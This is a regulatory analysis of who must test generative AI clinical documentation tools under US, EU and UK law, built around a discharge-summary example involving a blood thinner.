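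The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency would still regulate that software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The agency would also regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

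Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. A product that benefits from the policy is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the change as a bit confusing, since a specific directive still fails the third condition under the guidance. A future commissioner could reverse the policy without Congress, which is why the hospital association wants the agency to make it permanent.

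Covington also noted that the agency never defines "clinically appropriate". For the woman with the ulcer, restarting the blood thinner early risks another bleed and restarting it late risks a stroke, so two careful doctors might choose different dates. A tool that recommended one date would then fall outside the policy. For a patient who had never bled, resuming the drug might be the only sensible choice. What is appropriate varies by patient, but the vendor has to determine the product's legal status before the product is used on any of them.

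Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the new guidance as a boost for AI, but it hardly mentions AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) concluded that the agency still looks at whether a clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. That principle is reasonable for software that applies a published guideline, but with a general model, the clinician can check the cited notes and the guideline but can't follow how the model got from one to the other.

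### Which versions of the discharge tool anyone must test

Small changes to the tool in the running example would change its status. The table applies the guidance to seven versions of the tool. The answers are only probable, because the FDA decides hard cases on a product's details.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Must the vendor test it for the FDA before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Books the clinic visit and prepares the bill | Administrative support, not a device | No |
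| Summarises the chart and drafts discharge instructions for a physician to edit and sign | Not a device, if the physician can review the basis | No |
| Lists follow-up tests for the physician to consider | Not a device, on the same condition | No |
| Recommends one plan for the blood thinner to the physician | A device that the FDA leaves alone if only one plan is appropriate | No, while the policy lasts |
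| Warns the physician that she may bleed within 24 hours | Device | Yes |
| Reads her heart tracing | Device | Yes |
| Answers her questions about her medicines at home | Device, because the user is a patient | Usually, though the FDA leaves some patient software alone |

Hospitals have mostly bought the second version, and the FDA's examples come very close to it. The agency lists software that gathers possible post-operative instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers. Such software is not a device if it also meets the fourth condition. A vendor could fairly cite that example, although a general model writes new instructions, which is a more ambitious task than gathering existing ones.

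The physician counts as the user as long as a physician reviews the draft, even though the patient reads the printed page. If the hospital, short of staff at weekends, started sending drafts straight to patients, the software would be advising patients, a purpose the vendor never declared. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a note by the health law firm Hall Render, advises companies to look beyond their stated intended use to realistic outputs and interactions. It is less clear what the hospital would owe the FDA after making such a change on its own.

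The legal test depends heavily on the physician's review. A version that drafts instructions for a physician to review and a version that talks directly to patients could use the same model and make the same mistake about a blood thinner, in the same words. Federal law would require evidence before sale only for the version that talks to patients, on the assumption that a doctor will catch the mistake in the other.

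### What happens when the tool is a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has put most AI devices in the middle one. Their makers usually take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market in intended use, technological characteristics and performance. This is easier than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch, which is roughly what the FDA requires for the highest-risk devices. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through de novo classification, and makers of later products can then use it as their comparison.

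A vendor with a generative product may struggle to find anything to compare it with. The Congressional Research Service, like MedTech Dive, found no authorised generative device. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, reports that the agency cleared UpDoc, which includes a language model, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a generative device. The case also suggests that other vendors could win clearance by using the model for conversation and ordinary rules for medical decisions. This approach would be less useful for a chart summariser, whose main job is to produce text.

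In March 2026 the agency gave a breakthrough designation to a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI. The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers and faster attention from them, but doesn't permit it to sell the product.

Device law is also designed for products that stay much the same after review. A maker that significantly changes its device generally has to file again. Since 2022, the statute has let makers avoid some of these filings with a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes they intend to make and how they will assess each one. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

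If the discharge tool were a device and its vendor had such a plan, the plan might allow the vendor to replace the general model if the new version got the blood thinner right in at least 495 of 500 test cases and did no worse than the old one on the other medicines. In the fifth month the vendor would run those cases, find that the new model dropped the warning, and keep the old one. The FDA could also require the vendor to notify users of changes made under the plan. For the tool that hospitals actually use, the FDA does not require the vendor to run the test or give notice.

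These plans work best when the vendor controls the changes. Hall Render notes that generative systems may change in ways that nobody can fully specify in advance. A vendor can hardly describe next year's model before the developer has finished it. The vendor can promise to run a particular test on each new model, but the FDA would have to accept a plan that describes the change only vaguely.

When a tool is a device, the law also imposes duties after its sale. The maker must maintain a quality system and report serious adverse events. Hospitals must notify the maker when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and must also report the deaths to the FDA. These reporting rules don't cover errors by tools that aren't devices.

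### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, is the fullest account of how the agency might handle general models. It is not guidance or draft guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing a policy change or setting expectations for what companies should file, and it leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what it describes. The paper's ideas apply only to products that already qualify as devices, and Covington observed that the agency doesn't help developers determine which generative tools qualify.

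The agency would place each function of a product on a risk grid with two axes. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information that points to no particular action, to giving information that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes.

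Innolitics reproduces some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction less directive, and a chat that begins with general information can become directive after several turns. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier, since patients may be less able to check an answer. For tools that decide when someone needs urgent care, it would consider both missed emergencies and needless trips to hospital.

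"Resume your usual medicines" is directive and could severely harm the woman with the ulcer, so it would rank high on this grid if it came from a device. The grid probably wouldn't apply if the sentence appeared in a draft for a physician. Covington also found no explanation of how the grid relates to the existing three classes or how much evidence each part of it would require, so a vendor can't yet use it to plan a study.

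**Testing for competence.** The FDA would evaluate generative devices somewhat as medical boards and hospitals evaluate doctors, with a broad examination followed by observation in practice. The agency cites a similar idea from Patel and Blumenthal. It would test the final product as the vendor configures it for real use, rather than the general model, which keeps the main burden on the vendor. The agency's wording doesn't make clear whose configuration it would test when each hospital writes its own prompt.

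The examination stage, which the agency calls benchmarking, has ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the tool's purpose, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including knowledge of drugs a patient shouldn't take and calculations such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function. Two concern whether performance holds up when testers repeat or reword a question, and across different groups of patients. The last covers software that carries out several steps by itself.

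The FDA would expect vendors to set their methods and passing scores in advance, and to use judges independent of both the vendor and the model developer. A language model could be a judge if it met the same standard of independence. The agency is also asking whether qualified outside bodies could run parts of the assessment or maintain the test cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This could give independent testers an official role they now lack. The agency is wary of public benchmarks because the answers may have been in a model's training data, scores may have reached the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients.

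Benchmarks can miss problems with users and workflow, so a second stage, clinical confirmation, would follow. The agency lists five methods: running the tool on past patients' records, shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. Riskier products would need more demanding methods, and many products might never need a prospective study.

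Defining a pass is harder. The FDA suggests comparing open-ended outputs with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is more lenient and perhaps more realistic, because physicians' own discharge summaries also contain errors. Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has skipped an earlier question. Lenz says that pass marks should come from the product's design requirements, and that nobody has explained how to write those for a tool whose output varies.

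The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Manufacturers could rerun the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift. They could also repeat the tests after an update and compare the results with the original scores. The FDA is also asking who should do the monitoring, and names manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions as candidates.

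Innolitics is enthusiastic about this. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid by companies that would save money this way, but the argument is a good one for general models, which may change several times a year.

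The first patients bear the risk. Suppose a device drafts 40,000 sets of instructions a month for people on blood thinners and gets one in 200 wrong, or 200 a month. If independent clinicians review a random 200 drafts, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. By then doctors will have corrected some of the other wrong drafts, and patients will have gone home with others. Reviewing a larger sample would reveal the fault sooner, but someone, possibly the hospitals, would have to pay the reviewers.

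Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. Its guidance on some other devices already allows data gathered after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience its reviewers have been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the ideas about testing before sale fit existing processes. If so, the FDA could relax testing requirements before it was able to enforce monitoring, which would be bad for patients.

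**Master files for foundation models.** A vendor may need to give the FDA information that the model's developer won't share with the vendor. The FDA suggests that the developer send this information directly to the agency in a voluntary, confidential master file. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results by patient group, safeguards, and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a vendor could refer to the file in its application without reading it, and dozens of vendors could use the same file.

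The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. As Hall Render stresses, the vendor would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. The file would help reviewers and save some duplicated work, but the hospital would learn nothing from it and the vendor might learn little. Developers also have little incentive to take part, as the agency admits. They would be volunteering an account of their model's weaknesses to a regulator. If enough vendors wanted FDA clearance, they could create an incentive by preferring models that come with a file.

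Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, was still sorting through the responses in early November, and no draft guidance had followed. Guidance may take a long time. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and finished its guidance on change plans six years later. In the meantime, it set policy partly through individual decisions, and Covington dates the first approved change plans to 2020. Everyone else may likewise learn what the agency wants from the first few generative devices to get through review. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

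### Model cards and the health IT rule

A different part of the health department certifies the software that holds patients' records. Hospitals lose some Medicare payment if they don't use certified software, so the government can use certification to influence vendors whose AI tools aren't covered by device law.

Since January 2025, a certification rule called HTI-1 has required vendors that supply a predictive tool as part of their certified software to let users see 31 facts about it, in effect a model card. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its maker warns against, the data behind it, how the maker tested it and checked it for fairness, and how the maker keeps it up to date. The rule defines a predictive tool as one that learns from training data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That definition covers many generative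 tools, though a vendor might argue that a plain summary is not one of the listed outputs.

The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum performance. For some items, including results from testing on outside data, a vendor may state that the information isn't available. The disclosure requirement also doesn't apply to a separate product that the hospital buys from another company, or to the developer of the underlying general model. Still, knowing that test results are missing is useful to a buyer, who can ask why.

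In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model card requirements as part of HTI-5, a package it presented as deregulation. Comments closed in February 2026. The requirements stay in place until a final rule removing them takes effect, so a hospital that relies on the cards should check whether one has. Removing the requirements would matter most for tools that device law doesn't cover. No one has to show the FDA evidence about these tools, and without the card requirements, no federal rule would require vendors to show hospitals any either.

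### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Hospitals have one federal duty of their own that comes close to testing. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every hospital. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty took effect in May 2025 and applies whether or not a tool is a medical device or uses AI. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision did not affect the duty on decision tools.

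The rule was written for tools like kidney formulas with a term for race, which a hospital can find by reading the formula. A general model takes in the whole chart. Almost every note opens with the woman's age and sex, and the notes may also mention her race or the language she speaks. Arguably every chart summariser therefore uses the characteristics the rule lists, so listing the tools that use them does very little to help a hospital identify which ones discriminate.

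Suppose the tool gets the blood thinner wrong in 2% of drafts for English speakers and 4% for everyone else. A hospital would need to check roughly 1,100 drafts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, and few community hospitals could check that many.

The law doesn't require this of hospitals. The department said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital had customised the tool, what the vendor had disclosed about possible bias, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A small hospital could probably satisfy the rule by asking the vendor good questions and keeping the answers. A hospital that writes its own prompt may have to do more. The model cards would supply some of those answers, so removing the cards would make the hospital's duty harder to meet.

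The duty also concerns unfairness, not accuracy in general. A summariser that omitted blood thinners equally often for all patients would be dangerous, but it wouldn't breach this rule. Accreditors such as the Joint Commission may expect more of a hospital, but these federal rules do not require it to check whether a tool's drafts are correct.

### Who owes what

The table sets out the duties under these federal rules, leaving aside what a contract or a court might add.

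| Party | If the tool is a medical device | If it is not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | None, unless it sells the device itself | None | **No duty to test for medical use or to give notice of updates** |
| Vendor | Produce evidence for any required review, control changes, report serious adverse events | Model card for predictive tools supplied with certified record software, unless HTI-5 removes it | **No duty to test before sale or to monitor afterwards if the tool is not a device** |
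| Hospital | Report deaths and serious injuries; make reasonable efforts against discrimination | Make reasonable efforts against discrimination | **No duty to test accuracy on its own patients** |
| Clinician | No testing duty | No testing duty, though the exclusion assumes that a clinician can review the basis | **Nobody has to measure whether the review works** |
| Independent tester | No required role | No required role | **No right to see the model, the prompts or the vendor's results** |
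| FDA | Review evidence where the device's class requires it; oversee the device after sale | None | **No review of most chart summarisers** |

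## What European Union and British law requires of each party

Two laws can apply at once to an AI tool in a European hospital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the device regulation, has applied since 2021. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every industry and imposes its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so for now only the device regulation requires anyone to test a tool for its medical use, and only if the tool is a medical device.

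### When a tool counts as high-risk

Software is a medical device in the EU if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Official guidance excludes software that only stores, sends or searches records. A chart summariser does more than this, but its vendor can still argue that its purpose is administrative. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support whose reasoning a clinician can review. If the discharge tool recommended when the woman with the ulcer should restart her blood thinner, it would be a device even if her physician could easily check its reasoning.

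Devices fall into four classes by risk. Under the rule for software, a product that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second lowest, or higher if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. A vendor can certify most class I software itself, but from class IIa upwards it needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has authorised to check devices. The blood-thinner tool would probably be in class IIb or III, because restarting the drug too early could cause a fatal bleed. The FDA would not apply its device requirements to the same tool if only one plan was clinically appropriate.

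The AI Act builds on this classification by treating an AI system that is a device, or a safety component of one, as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's certificate. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) gives official answers on how the two laws apply together. OpenRegulatory's guide to those answers, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), notes that the AI Act doesn't change a device's class and that manufacturers can add the new paperwork to their existing files and quality systems.

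A tool can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use. The list includes sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public health services. These uses count even if no notified body assesses the software.

A summariser that its vendor sells as help with paperwork may well fall outside both categories. Neither law would then require anyone to test its drafts, and the result is roughly the same under American law.

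### What the vendor tests and the notified body checks

If the tool is a medical device, its vendor must carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented case that the product is safe and does for patients what the vendor claims. For software, this usually means showing that the output is medically meaningful, that the software produces it correctly, and that it helps the intended patients in the intended setting. After sale, the vendor must keep collecting evidence and report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days.

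The AI Act will add duties aimed at the ways AI fails. Before sale, the vendor will have to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Its test data must reflect the places where the tool will be used. It must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions and design the tool so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. To meet the oversight duty, a vendor would have to take results like NYU Langone's seriously, but the Act doesn't expressly require a trial with physicians.

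It also does not set a pass mark. A vendor could decide that 98% of blood-thinner instructions must be right, which allows one wrong draft in 50, and it would be up to the notified body to object.

Notified bodies mostly read files and audit quality systems. For high-risk AI, they will also be able to demand more evidence, run their own tests if they find the vendor's inadequate, and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. On paper, this puts them in a stronger position than the FDA. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body also examines the product as the vendor submits it, which won't include prompts that a hospital writes later.

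The model will be hard to inspect if the vendor rents it. To address this, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendments known as the digital omnibus, requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. This is stronger than the voluntary master files that the FDA has suggested. But the law doesn't specify what happens if a very large developer refuses a small vendor access. Presumably the vendor has to find another model.

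The same amendments let vendors of AI devices test them in real conditions before sale, alone or with a hospital, under a testing plan. A vendor could use this for shadow deployment. Other rules on testing devices with patients still apply.

### What the hospital does as deployer

The device regulation asks little of a hospital that simply uses a device. Governments must encourage clinicians to report incidents, but the regulation itself doesn't compel them to. The AI Act will require more. Suppose that the discharge tool were a certified device and the postponed duties were already in force. The hospital would have to:

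- use the tool according to the vendor's instructions
- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the training, and the authority, to overrule it
- make sure that the records it feeds in are relevant and representative, so far as it controls them
- monitor the tool, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell the vendor and the authorities if the tool appears dangerous, and stop using it.

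None of these duties requires the hospital to test the tool on its own charts before using it. A hospital could meet them all and still not discover the bad heading in its own prompt, "Keep taking", until after a patient had bled.

The hospital must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions for use, so the vendor determines how demanding that duty is. If the instructions require a physician to read 150 drafts every quarter, the hospital must provide the physician. If they recommend only "regular review", almost any review is enough. Vendors have some incentive to write strict instructions, which shift work to the hospital and give the vendor something to cite if problems arise later. They also have a reason to write lax ones, because hospitals will prefer a product that takes less work to run.

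EU data protection law normally restricts the use of facts such as ethnicity, but the omnibus lets a hospital use them, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to look for harmful bias. It expressly does not oblige hospitals to look for such bias, whereas US law does.

Patients are entitled to less disclosure than they asked the FDA for. A chatbot that talks to patients must make clear that it is AI. For the listed high-risk uses, the hospital must also tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them. This second duty doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the woman could go home with instructions from a fully regulated tool and never learn that a model wrote them.

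The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI originally had to do their best to ensure that staff understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### What the developer of the general model owes

Unlike American device law, the AI Act puts duties directly on companies that train general models. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the authorities this documentation on request. It must also publish a summary of its training data and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.

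This last duty should help the vendor of the discharge tool, which otherwise has to guess. The Act's minimum list covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its acceptable uses and the origin of its data, but not test results of any kind, which go in the file for the authorities. A vendor might argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without seeing how it performed, which seems right, but the developer can reply that it has supplied everything on the list. The developer owes the hospital none of this information unless the hospital itself builds something on the model.

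The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level the leading models have passed. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents.

Whether this covers clinical safety depends on how the Act defines systemic risk. The definition includes harm to public health that can spread through the many products built on one model. If a leading model had the susceptibility to bad advice that Mount Sinai found, and 300 hospitals used it to write discharge instructions, the harm would spread in this way.

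But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the advanced capabilities of the strongest models, and believing a bad note is a weakness that smaller models share. The code of practice that most leading developers follow names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could assess all four thoroughly without asking its model any questions about blood thinners. The EU's requirement for evidence of clinical safety currently comes from the device regulation, and a model developer that makes no device doesn't have to produce any.

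### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital can take on the provider's duties, including testing, in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system that is not high-risk, expressly including a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk. The table applies these rules to things hospitals might plausibly do once the high-risk duties are in force. Some of the answers are guesses, because no court has interpreted the article.

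| What the hospital does | Does it become the provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's summariser as sold | No | It is only a deployer |
| Adds the heading "Keep taking" to the prompt | No | The purpose is the same, although the prompt causes errors |
| Tells the summariser to recommend a restart date for blood thinners | Probably, unless the exemption for in-house devices applies | The tool now has a medical purpose and would need a notified body |
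| Has nurses use a general chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency | Yes | The Act lists this use as high-risk |
| Sells or presents a certified device under the hospital's own name | Yes, though a contract can share out the work | The name is enough |
| Replaces the general model inside a certified device | Probably | The vendor's assessment didn't plan for the change |
| Learns that one doctor asked a chatbot about one patient | Probably not | The hospital hasn't given the chatbot a new purpose |

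The clearest case is in the emergency department. Suppose the hospital pays for a general chatbot so that staff can write letters, and a manager then issues a one-page protocol telling staff to paste in the nurse's notes, ask for an urgency score from one to five, and see patients in that order. The hospital has now created a high-risk system. It would need a risk management process, tests against thresholds set in advance, technical documentation, a quality system and a monitoring plan. For most listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so the hospital might have to assess itself. If the system is also a medical device, as a triage tool may well be, it must go through the device procedure instead under the omnibus.

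The hospital would need the chatbot company's help to do any of this properly. Under the omnibus, the original provider must supply a new provider with documentation, an account of the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and any careful company will include that statement in its terms. The hospital would then have all the testing duties but no right to the information that would make the tests useful, so the sensible response is not to issue the protocol.

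That may be what the legislators wanted. It is still odd that the change of duties depends on the purpose of the tool and hardly at all on the danger of what the hospital did. The "Keep taking" heading could send dozens of patients home with the wrong instructions, and the hospital would remain a deployer with no duty to test its prompt. (Who pays for the harm is a separate question, partly for the EU's product liability directive.)

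### Tools that a hospital makes for itself

Most of the device regulation's requirements don't apply to devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, and no notified body checks these devices. The hospital must still meet the regulation's basic standards of safety and performance, work under a suitable quality system, document the design, publish a declaration, and review its experience with the device in use. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

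A European hospital that built something like Stanford's ChatEHR could use this exemption if the tool were a device. The condition about equivalent products would get harder to meet every year as more vendors obtained certificates. The ban on transfers matters more for small hospitals. If a large teaching hospital spent a year building and testing a discharge tool, it couldn't give the tool to a nearby community hospital. The smaller hospital would have to buy one or build its own with far fewer people to test it.

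The exemption may also remove the AI Act's testing duties, because a device is high-risk under the Act only if it needs a notified body, and an in-house device doesn't. If that reading is right, the hospital that told its summariser to recommend restart dates might avoid becoming a high-risk provider by treating the result as a device of its own making. It's doubtful whether adding a paragraph of instructions to another company's product counts as making a device, and an authority might reasonably decide that it doesn't. But the law probably does require less outside checking when a hospital builds its own tool than when it buys one, on the theory that the builder knows its patients and is responsible for them.

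### What the EU has postponed, and who enforces the rest

The European Union's reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling vendors how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise vendors.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
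| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Vendors can keep selling products already on the market by the relevant date under the old rules until the design changes significantly, at which point all the new duties apply. A scanner with a fixed algorithm could be exempt for years. A vendor that rents a general model will find it harder to keep its product unchanged, because the developer eventually retires the old version. If moving to a new model counts as a significant change, which it often should, the exemption would end with the first such move. Some vendors may delay adopting a safer model to keep the exemption.

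By August 2027 the European Commission must also identify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can exempt devices from the overlapping parts of the AI Act. Until then, nobody will know exactly what the Act requires of AI device vendors.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device regulation and move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. The omnibus has already moved machinery to that list, but in July 2026 it left medical devices where they were. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products on that list, and the EU instead writes the requirements for manufacturers into each industry's own law. Unless the EU also rewrote deployers' duties into device law, hospitals could lose their duties to oversee and monitor AI devices before those duties took effect. The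 proposal would also put some software into lower risk classes, which would mean fewer checks by notified bodies.

National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement. National device authorities enforce the rules on medical devices, and will normally enforce the AI Act's duties for those devices too. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems when the same provider makes both the system and the model, with exceptions for some sectors. If a hospital misused a general chatbot, it would answer to a national authority, while the company that made the chatbot could answer to the Commission. If the cause of an error were unclear, each authority could investigate only the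 party it supervises.

### England's paired standards

Britain has left the EU and has no AI Act. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device regulation, and the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms that the proposed changes would apply there too. Unlike the US and the EU, England has had two standards since 2009 that divide the safety work on health software between the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it, whether or not the software is a medical device.

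NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes how the two standards divide duties between manufacturers and hospitals. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in clinical risk management. DCB0160 puts similar duties on the hospital for its own use of the product.

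For the discharge tool, the vendor's safety officer would start a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong, and might enter "draft omits a medicine that doctors have paused". The officer would rate how likely and how serious this is, record what the vendor has done about it (perhaps adding links to the source notes), and write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital's safety officer would read these documents and add what the vendor couldn't know, such as the "Keep taking" heading and the 5 a.m. draft. The hospital might change the heading, move the draft to the afternoon and name someone to check blood thinners. If the vendor replaced the model in the fifth month, both officers would have to review their logs again.

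This arrangement gives each party the part of the work that it can see, and it requires someone at the hospital to look for local hazards before the tool goes live. But neither standard sets an error rate or a number of charts to check, so an officer can describe a risk without measuring it, for example by rating the likelihood of the blood-thinner hazard as low without having read a single draft.

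The standards also have less legal force than they appear to. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, but according to the review documents, health bodies need only "have regard" to the current versions, which date from 2018. They must take the standards seriously but may depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since allowed future versions to bind health bodies outright and, since February 2026, IT suppliers as well.

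In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted to keep the standards mandatory. They also said the standards had serious gaps on AI and on monitoring after launch, and that compliance checks were too weak. Their criticisms are more informative than their support, which could be expected from people who make or use these systems and from safety officers whose jobs depend on the standards. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026.

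### AI note-taking tools as a test of the split

NHS England has applied the standards to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes or letters. Under its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a hospital should complete its DCB0160 documents, confirm that the supplier has completed DCB0129, and audit the output once the tool is in use. The hospital should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The rules still apply to the supplier during a pilot, which can last up to four months. A hospital without the skills for this work can ask for help from its integrated care board, the body that plans local NHS services.

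NHS England also keeps a registry where suppliers post their safety evidence for every hospital to read, which could save a lot of repeated work. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the file is complete. Sharing the evidence will make hospitals less careful if each one assumes that somebody else has examined it.

On July 29, 2026, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, settled which of these tools are medical devices. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes a product that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit, which is almost the same as the running example. The MHRA decided that this product isn't a device, provided it doesn't recommend anything new. A product that offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses is a device, even with a disclaimer. A plain note-taker is also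 a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, arguing that these tools select what is important enough to include, which can influence treatment as much as explicit advice does. It complained that identical software could face different rules depending on how it is marketed, and the MHRA's example of the plain note-taker confirms this. It also warned that more of the responsibility for errors would now fall on clinicians and hospitals. Previously, suppliers had to register their products as class I devices to join the NHS registry.

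The college is right about who becomes responsible, but hospitals may have lost less testing than it implies, because class I manufacturers declare their own compliance and no outside body examines the product before sale. Registration did, however, put the supplier under the regulator's authority and require it to report serious incidents. For tools that aren't devices, that oversight and reporting now have to come from the paired standards and the hospital's contract.

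NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospital leaders on the same day and also signed by the MHRA's chief executive, shows how much depends on the contract. It says boards should make sure the contract gives them rights to monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A hospital with that clause could insist on rerunning its blood-thinner cases before the vendor changed the model. But a small hospital may struggle to get the clause from a large vendor, and a right to manage updates is only useful if the hospital has staff free to test them.

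A commission set up by the MHRA to advise on new rules reported on September 10, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision, with fuller authorisation depending on their results in real use. It also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, stronger enforcement, and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record.

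HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes proposals to give manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators distinct responsibilities. Contracts would record the risk controls that the seller and buyer each promised. The commission worried that frontline staff might otherwise be "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after a tool goes live. Hospitals would get a toolbox for judging whether they were ready to use a product and a shared collection of other hospitals' methods. Manufacturers that broke the rules could face fines.

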